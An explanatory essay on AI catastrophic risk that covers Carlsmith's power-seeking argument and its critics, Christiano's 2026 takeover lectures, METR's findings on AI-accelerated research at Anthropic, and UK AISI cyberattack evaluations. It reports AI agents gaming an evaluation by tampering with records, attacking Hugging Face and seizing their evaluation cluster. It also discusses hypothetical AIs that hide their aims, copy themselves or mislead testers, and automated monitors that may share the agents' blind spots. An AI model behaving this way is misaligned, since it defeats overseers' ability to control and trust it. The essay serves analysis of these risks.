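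Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make the total too low. Someone who is 90% confident in each of six premises ends up with 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 53%, for all of them together, which may be much lower than their direct judgement of the conclusion. People are often reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, so extra premises tend to push the total down. They may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge a later one. Carlsmith replies that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but conceded that the check was weak because he was by then used to thinking in six steps.

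Carlsmith acknowledges that the figure is unstable. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high guesses for each premise, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. The figure excludes catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI. It is a lower bound even for the risk from power-seeking systems, since some could do harm without meeting every premise.

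In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to over 10%. He gave no new figures for the separate premises, but raising both of his 40% figures to 57% and leaving the others unchanged would bring the total to slightly more than 10%.

In September 2025 Carlsmith gave a talk at the University of Texas at Austin, published as *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), about what he considers the highest-stakes version of the alignment problem. In it he uses a simpler division into two claims, that AI systems will be in a position to disempower humanity if they choose to, and that they might be motivated to do so. The first is mostly about capability and access, and the second about propensity.

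### Would such systems seek power?

Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence is that, by default, a strategic planner with faulty objectives will probably tend to seek power in some circumstances, because power is useful for most objectives. He says this is an empirical claim that could be false. A strategic version of the grid system might scheme to favour one town but never consider plans that involve gaining power. Training might produce such systems, since developers will penalise any grab for power that they see. But the system would have to understand that power would help it and still skip every plan that involved gaining it, which Carlsmith suspects is delicate to train.

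The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the general thesis in his 2024 paper *Instrumental Divergence*. He asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were drawn at random. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and prefer choices that keep more choices open later. He did not find a general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including survival and resources, and concluded that rationality gives at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute even the tendency to preserve desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that an agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal.

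Gallow's result seriously weakens the claim that nearly *any* aim leads to a grab for power. Many possible aims are served as well by shutting down as by taking over a country. The counting argument above works only because it treats all ten endings as equally attractive.

Carlsmith can accept much of this, because his claim is about systems that people would build for real jobs. Developers will want a system to earn money, run experiments or win contracts, rather than pursue aims drawn at random, and money, computers and influence help with such jobs. However, this reply also weakens the argument, because developers who choose the jobs can also try to choose aims that don't reward unwanted power. The argument then depends on how well training instils the aims that developers want, which is an engineering question that decision theory can't settle.

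Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, denies that capable machines would want to dominate anyone. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans and other animals evolved by competing to survive, and that social animals such as primates also acquired a drive for status. AI did not evolve this way, they argued, so it has no reason to have a survival instinct or an urge to rule.

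This is a plausible account of where human ambition comes from, but it doesn't answer Russell's coffee robot, which has no survival instinct and keeps itself running only because it can't otherwise deliver the coffee. LeCun's better point is that engineers can build in safeguards, such as a rule against harming people that outweighs any errand, and can correct the objectives when they see unwanted behaviour. Russell doubts that anyone can anticipate all the necessary rules. They agree that a badly specified objective could make a capable machine dangerous, but they dispute how hard it is to specify a good one. That difficulty is also the premise Carlsmith was most torn about.

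People raise a similar doubt based on human behavior, since most people care about survival, food and shelter but don't spend their lives trying to gain as much power as possible. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously. Part of the explanation is surely that few people have a realistic chance of great power, and that many would consider the necessary steps wrong. A capable AI system might have that chance, and whether it would consider those steps wrong again depends on its training.

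Katja Grace, of AI Impacts, questioned how goal-directed useful AI would be. In 2022 she published *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case*, a long list of gaps in the standard argument that AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk"). She noted that "goal-directed" can describe a perfectly consistent agent that reshapes everything it can reach to suit one objective, or something much looser, such as a person who drops plans that conflict with habits or promises. Companies have good reasons to want AI that gets things done, but the looser kind may do that well enough, and it is much less clear that it would be dangerous. She also doubted that many goals make it worth trying to take over the world. An AI that manages a firm's accounts, for instance, would gain little from a coup, which would take a lot of resources and probably fail.

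Adam Bales, a philosopher who works on AI risk, makes a related point in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). He argues that even if a highly capable AI would not let anyone exploit its preferences, it does not follow that the AI must act as if it were maximising expected utility. Some writers draw this inference, which is a common reason for expecting very consistent agents. To see how preferences can be exploited, suppose someone prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples. A trader can sell this person a pear for a plum and a penny, then an apple for the pear and a penny, then a plum for the apple and a penny, and repeat the cycle indefinitely.

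These objections apply more strongly to older versions of the argument than to Carlsmith's. He avoids assuming that an AI system maximises expected utility or has a single fixed goal. He requires only that its behaviour be enough like planning that people can predict it by treating it as planning. The power-seeking he describes also includes acts far less drastic than a coup, such as making unauthorised copies of itself, getting access to extra computing resources, or misleading the people who test it. Such acts can take little effort, so even a modest goal could make them worthwhile. But the less consistent a system is, the less reason there is to expect many small acts to add up to an attempt to take control.

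MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* gives a more pessimistic answer to LeCun and Grace. It argues that goal-oriented behaviour comes with competence at long, difficult tasks. A system that can build a business or finish a research programme has to notice obstacles and find ways around them, and it can't do that reliably unless something in it keeps steering towards the result. Developers have strong commercial reasons to train systems to do this. Such a system would not need an urge to dominate in order to resist human interference, because the interference is one more obstacle to its task. MIRI also argues that present methods would very probably give a superintelligence the wrong goals, that building one would then be lethal to humanity, and that governments should stop such work.

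The first part of MIRI's argument has held up better than LeCun's reassurance, because companies are trying to build agents that persist at long tasks. Whether such agents would also be determined to overcome *people* depends on how narrowly training ties their persistence to permitted methods. Employees pursue difficult projects for years, and hardly any steal from the company to finish on time. MIRI thinks this restraint comes from human values that training will not reproduce in a machine. That may be right, but it is a claim about training, and better evidence that systems are competent doesn't establish it.

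### Would people fail to stop them?

Carlsmith thinks people would more likely than not contain even very costly failures. A system that stole money or took over infrastructure would lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. He gives examples of societies holding back a technology. Accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and people have refrained from cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons.

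He describes several ways this correction might fail. If AI improves very quickly, for instance because AI does the research, there may be too little time to learn from early accidents. Safe systems may cost more or perform worse than risky ones, which would put careful companies at a disadvantage. A system with long-term aims might also behave well for years after its release, because an open bid for power would probably fail, and then act when some other crisis improved its odds. This last possibility makes the argument harder to test, since a long record of good behaviour would then be weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

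Grace objected to this part of the argument by comparing AI systems to large corporations, which pursue goals, can do far more than any individual, and care more about profit than about human welfare for its own sake. By the same reasoning, she argued, we should expect corporations to seize control and ruin the future. Most people don't expect this, so the argument must leave something out.

Carlsmith anticipated the comparison with corporations in a footnote. Corporations consist of people, so they can't think much better than their best employees, and those employees have consciences, families and fears of prison. A corporation made up entirely of AI systems would lack these limits. This is a good reply, but it concedes part of the objection. Being more capable than an individual and having different goals is evidently not enough to make something uncontrollable. Either the gap in ability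 must be far larger than the one between a person and a company, or the usual human restraints must be absent.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), Bales also asks what those two terms mean and what would have to be true for takeover to lead to disempowerment. The second question is fair because one party can gain power without another losing it. For example, a country can grow richer and better armed while its neighbours still govern themselves. Carlsmith considers outcomes in which people share power with systems they can't remove, but he expects these arrangements to be unstable if the systems have long-term aims, since the systems would keep having reasons and opportunities to gain more power.

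Carlsmith assigns a probability of 95% to the last premise, that permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe, and discusses it less than the others. He uses "existential catastrophe" for an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation, so people could survive one. He objects to people losing power without choosing to, but he doesn't assume that they should keep it forever. Some AI systems may deserve moral concern, and sharing power with them might eventually be right.

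### Christiano's lectures

The most prominent recent version of the argument comes from Paul Christiano, who gave the three Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. He runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking only for himself. In the transcript in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he opens with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

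Carlsmith defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth as humans do today. An ordinary person or the President of the United States would be as helpless to stop them as one individual trying to stop the US military. Carlsmith thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require it.

The lectures follow the same division as Carlsmith's talk. The first covers why AI systems might try to take over, and the second why they might succeed. The third covers what to do. Christiano proposes, among other things, slowing down now until companies and governments have the security and institutions to stop later if they need to.

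Christiano's account of motive relies less on philosophy than the older ones did. Developers train models by rewarding high scores, and he argues that this produces models that want high scores and will increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. His main example is from earlier in 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity task cheated to improve their scores. They tampered with records, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and gained control of the computer cluster running their evaluation. Christiano argues that this followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

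The incident is much better evidence for instrumental convergence than hide-and-seek, because the agents were attacking real computers against their developers' wishes. They sought control over the evaluation, which was useful for the score. But the two missing elements are the ones that critics such as LeCun say a machine has no reason to acquire. Christiano told reporters in October that this and similar events caused "very small-scale harms" (BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, 2026). He added that much more powerful systems, trained on a wider range of tasks, might do irreversible harm.

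In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says many people probably don't believe that such an incident could grow out of control. He gives the classical argument that it could. If a task is hard enough, the best strategy may be to take over the grading, hide this from the company, and then gain enough control that nobody can reverse it. He also lists ways it could end well. A system might stop once it had its reward, it might hold back because the risks were too great, or people might notice in time to put things right. We can't tell from the incident which of these outcomes is most likely.

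The second lecture is about capability. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano suggests that if progress since 2018 is any guide, the world could have billions of AI systems in four years that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. He expects them to have advantages in hacking, persuasion, controlling robots and designing weapons. This could happen sooner if AI speeds up AI research. To show the current pace, he cites a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he says that AI systems completed fewer than 2% of these jobs acceptably a year ago and now complete about 40%.

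This is a striking increase in useful ability, but it is weaker evidence about takeover, because a freelancer's client wants the job done, while a government under attack would resist. In October, Christiano forecast a real chance that within six to eighteen months, *if* AI systems wanted to escape or fight human control, people would find it very hard to prevail.

### What the estimates measure

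Christiano has given several estimates of takeover risk, though he told his Toronto audience that any number is subjective opinion because he has no quantitative model of takeover and no comparable past events to count. Infobae, citing the technology site Gizmodo, reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". That may be a smaller change than it sounds, because 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% when compared as ratios.

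Others have estimated the chance of extinction, which is a different event. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, said in September that he saw a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance not unreasonable. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, the researcher and author Gary Marcus accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological threats and disinformation, but sees no credible short-term scenario in which humanity disappears.

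Two older exercises involved larger groups. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, forecast existential risks.

| Source of the estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
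|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | About 5%, raised in 2022 to over 10% |
| Tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Tournament, AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Mostly without a deadline | 5% or 10% (median), depending on the question |
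| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Closer to 10% than to 1% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if developers build as fast and as easily as they can | Not stated | About 50% |

Averaging these numbers would be a mistake, as would treating the lowest and highest as a margin of error. People could survive a takeover, so someone can consistently give takeover a 15% probability and extinction a much lower one. The group figures also predate the systems and incidents that alarmed Christiano in 2026. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and their skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

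The estimates are also not independent. Many of the people who give them have read the same books and know one another. Carlsmith admits that he and the people he discusses these questions with most are heavily selected for concern about AI. Researchers who find the idea silly are less likely to spend months on it or give an estimate, so public estimates may skew high. Employees of AI companies may have reasons to give either higher or lower estimates.

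The spread in these estimates makes certainty in either direction hard to justify. People with detailed knowledge of the technology give probabilities above 10%, experienced forecasters have given less than 1%, and neither group has made an obvious logical error. Christiano's own estimates also vary severalfold depending on how developers behave. He puts the risk at roughly 50% if they take the fastest and easiest path, but he doesn't expect them to, so he hopes the risk is much lower.

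## AI that does AI research

AI development is one of the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues list. Unlike breaking into a network or designing a poison, it harms nobody directly. Researchers worry about it because it could produce the other eight, perhaps faster than people can test for them or prepare defences. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were using their own models to help build the next ones, and both had published figures about it.

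### Good's argument as a growth model

The idea goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He also thought human survival depended on building such a machine early.

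"Unquestionably" is too strong. A machine might be able to design a better one but need longer for each improvement than for the last. Progress would then slow down even with no humans in the way. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, analyse this with a standard economic model of research, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. ("Recursive self-improvement" usually means AI that improves AI, though writers disagree about how much of the work it must do.)

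Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power developers need to train a model of a given ability. When *A* doubles, half the computing power is enough. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then, for some constant *c*,

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

Here λ is the return to research labour, so doubling the labour multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup>. The other exponent, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 1 and research labour is fixed, each doubling of *A* takes twice as long as the one before.

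If AI systems do all the research, better software lets the same computers do more of it, so we can assume that *L* grows in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *L* makes the growth rate of *A* proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>, which rises as *A* grows only if λ is larger than β. The table shows two cases with β = 1, in which the first doubling takes a year.

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
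| Length of each doubling compared with the last | About 87% | About 123% |
| Length of the tenth doubling | About 3½ months | About 6½ years |
| Time for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement | Just under 6 years | About 30 years |

With λ = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for this mathematical case, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. No real process could reach infinity, because chips, electricity or data would run short and the model would stop applying. With λ = 0.7, Good's machine exists and keeps designing better machines, but there is no intelligence explosion in this sense.

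The slower case could still be harmful, because the amount of labour may jump when AI first takes over the research. If it rises tenfold and λ is 0.7, progress becomes five times as fast almost at once. Each doubling then takes 23% longer than the last, but the software would improve about two-hundredfold before progress slowed to its original pace.

### How much of the research AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* so that outsiders could follow what was happening there. One of the measurements, the R&D Automation Index, estimates how much of Anthropic's AI research its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large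 parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. Anthropic calculated these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges that companies have no standard way to measure this and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026).

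The rise is so large that measurement error probably doesn't explain all of it, but the 26% doesn't measure a gain in speed. If it were a share of working hours, and AI did that share instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before. Something like this has happened with Anthropic's code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck.

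OpenAI also published an update in September on automating its research, as Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The company says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This target and the company's own view of its progress are weaker evidence than figures on work AI has already done.

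METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems from outside the companies that build them, measures a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% figure matters more when a company can tolerate many failures because it can check the results quickly and try again. If someone has to spend a day finding each mistake, the 80% figure matters more.

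The test can no longer measure the newest models precisely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. So the time horizon is good evidence of how fast models improved up to that point, but it can't currently show whether they are now improving faster.

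### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewing staff. Their main conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

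The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain.

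Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant, so research can speed up a lot while people still run it. Earlier in the year, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

The assessment also shows why staff surveys are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. In informal polls, employees said that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but the company as a whole had sped up only about twofold. Wishful or careless answers probably explain some of the gap, and METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. But a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast must still wait for experiments to finish and for colleagues to review the work. In 2025 an experiment by Joel Becker and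 colleagues at METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive.

Anthropic's published estimates had been lower. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5, estimated 1.7 times. METR says its figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 estimate because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. METR also compared public and private versions of the company's August risk report and judged that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That judgment makes it harder to dismiss the company's figures as marketing, even though Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public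 and might have wanted to appear to be moving fast.

There are still good reasons to doubt the twofold figure. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate broader progress. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speed-up could help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full reply, in which he promised that the company would publish its own analysis.

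Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Mowshowitz went further and wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. An estimate that could be as low as 1.3 is weak support for that conclusion, and a single doubling of speed doesn't show whether the speed will keep rising.

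### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human staff and training compute. A company can double its pace without reaching this point. In September 2026 they concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough", though it seemed to be getting stronger. The lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR, so this assessment and the November one come from connected institutions.

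They reached this conclusion by multiplying three quantities, whose product must exceed 1:

1. The return to research, which is λ divided by β in the model above. They estimate it by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
2. The effect of better software on capability. On the Epoch index, a tenfold improvement is worth about 15 points, which gives 6.5 in the units of their formula.
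3. The effect of capability on research, meaning how much each extra index point adds to research effort. Nobody has measured this well.

If the other two figures are right, each index point has to add at least 15% to research productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching between them would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI coding tools had no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers had reported that a recent model made them four times as productive. Spread over those 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point, compounded, and even this is probably too high.

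The 9% may already be above the threshold. Estimates of how fast software efficiency improves range from about threefold to tenfold a year, and using tenfold while leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%. But the threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than in the older data. If software hasn't improved correspondingly faster, the return to research is below 1, which raises the threshold. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and a recent index point may be worth much more to researchers than an earlier one.

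I. J. Good's argument also leaves out bottlenecks. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other work rather than final training runs. An AI system can propose a thousand ideas in an afternoon, but testing them still requires chips. AI will also speed up some parts of research more than others. If two necessary steps each use half the computing power and AI reduces one to almost none, the total falls by only about half. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about them several times during the assessment and had little confidence in that conclusion.

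Another possibility is that AI improves rapidly at research whose results are easy to score, such as making a program run faster, and much more slowly at anything that needs judgement or new kinds of data. Cunningham and colleagues consider this "narrow" acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could bring remarkable results in software and mathematics without a matching change in the rest of the economy. But narrow progress could lead to broader progress, for example if such a system discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

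The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that an intelligence explosion requires implausible assumptions about growth. Ideas usually get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up an entire process, and exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance. Each additional 15 points on the Epoch index similarly takes about ten times as much computing power or an equivalent improvement in software.

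Thorstad makes a strong case against the claim that machines will soon be many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and people who make that claim should have to explain what will keep growth accelerating for so long. The case is much weaker against the more modest claim that research might go several times faster for a few years. Whether linear progress on an index is harmless depends on what systems can do at each point, and fifteen points is roughly the difference between a model that gave programmers no clear benefit and one that did a substantial share of their work.

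### Why speed could cause harm

Faster progress can save lives by bringing cures sooner, but many of the things that protect people don't automatically speed up when AI does. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and Anthropic finished training at least one new model in that time. If lawmakers need two years to pass a law and AI progresses at twice its old rate, their law will apply to systems that would once have taken four years to arrive. Companies also need time to install security updates, and workers who lose their jobs need time to find new ones.

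Faster progress also leaves less time to learn from accidents, as Carlsmith warned. If the gap between a small failure and a large one shrinks from five years to one, recalls and new laws may come too late. Rapid progress also makes a lead more valuable, since a company or government that is six months ahead could have systems far more capable than anyone else's. Cunningham and colleagues worry that this could create large imbalances of power, even between developers with fairly similar technical skill.

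Human oversight is already stretched at Anthropic. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. This may be a sensible way to use scarce human attention, but AI does almost all the monitoring. If the monitors have the same blind spots as the agents, people have little chance of finding out by reading 50 transcripts a week.

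AI could also speed up protective work, including safety research and fixing insecure software. How much this helps depends on what companies use AI for. In one week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power Anthropic spent on AI research, and about 12% of the portion spent on AI-driven research. The company calls these estimates conservative and points out that some safety research needs people more than computers.

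Local political opposition may also slow AI development. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. New AI also often takes a long time to spread through the economy, but slow adoption by ordinary businesses gives less protection against an acceleration limited to a few fields, such as software. Results in software are among the easiest to check. For example, it is easy to test whether an attack program gets into a computer.

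By September 2026, some of the people building these systems were themselves arguing that AI was advancing too fast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He warned that without more work on safeguards, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). METR was assessing his company at the time.

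Alexandr Wang, who leads AI development at Meta, published a similar warning in November. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that progress in nearly every field could exceed what people can "understand or monitor". He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement.

The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* explains that Wang's reasoning started from a claim in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had said that he and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. Independent mathematicians reportedly think the proof is almost certainly valid. Wang considers AI research far less demanding than such a proof, so he expects models to automate that research and then improve themselves.

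That inference is less certain than it sounds. A computer can check a proof, and a mathematician doesn't need thousands of chips to test an idea, but AI research depends heavily on experiments. Wang himself lists experimentation among the things still holding AI back. He may be right that the models are clever enough, but the bottlenecks that Cunningham and colleagues describe would still apply.

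Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the main point of Wang's warning but complained that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so, Common Dreams reports. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejected the premise, arguing that superintelligence isn't coming and that the danger comes from the people who control the technology. Wang did point out that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had asked all AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of pursuing recursive self-improvement. This would leave less computing power for experiments and AI researchers, but companies would be free to ignore the request.

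## Cyberattack: Claude Mythos Preview in a simulated network

Hacking is one of the easiest AI abilities to test, because researchers can build a test network and see whether a model takes it over. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It was the first model to take control of the whole network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

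### The test

AISI's simulation, The Last Ones, represents a company network of about 20 computers, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, so the test measured its capability, not its propensity to attack.

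Many earlier tests were puzzles that required a model to find a weakness and retrieve hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. A real attack is harder because each step depends on earlier ones. If a model had the same chance of completing each of the 32 steps it reached, that chance would have to be about 96% for it to finish 3 attempts in 10. At 98% it would finish more than half, so a small gain in reliability can greatly increase the number of complete attacks.

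Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3. (AISI's first report on GPT-5.5 gave 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.) A second company had therefore reached roughly the same level within weeks.

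Ten attempts is a small sample. Even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, their results would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Better evidence of improvement comes from Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The first version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never finished, but the newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

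Like METR, AISI measures models' time horizons. It does so for hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. It is hard to tell by how much, because only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more and the two models solved nearly all of them.

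### What the simulation lacked

The Last Ones had no staff looking for intruders and lacked defensive software that companies often use. The test didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms, and the model started with access to the network, which a real attacker must first obtain. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

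Defenders could make a big difference to such a long attack. If they had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder at each of 32 steps, they would detect about four in five attacks before they finished.

AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best results on The Last Ones in July, never solved it.

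| Simulation | Model | Results published | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
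| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

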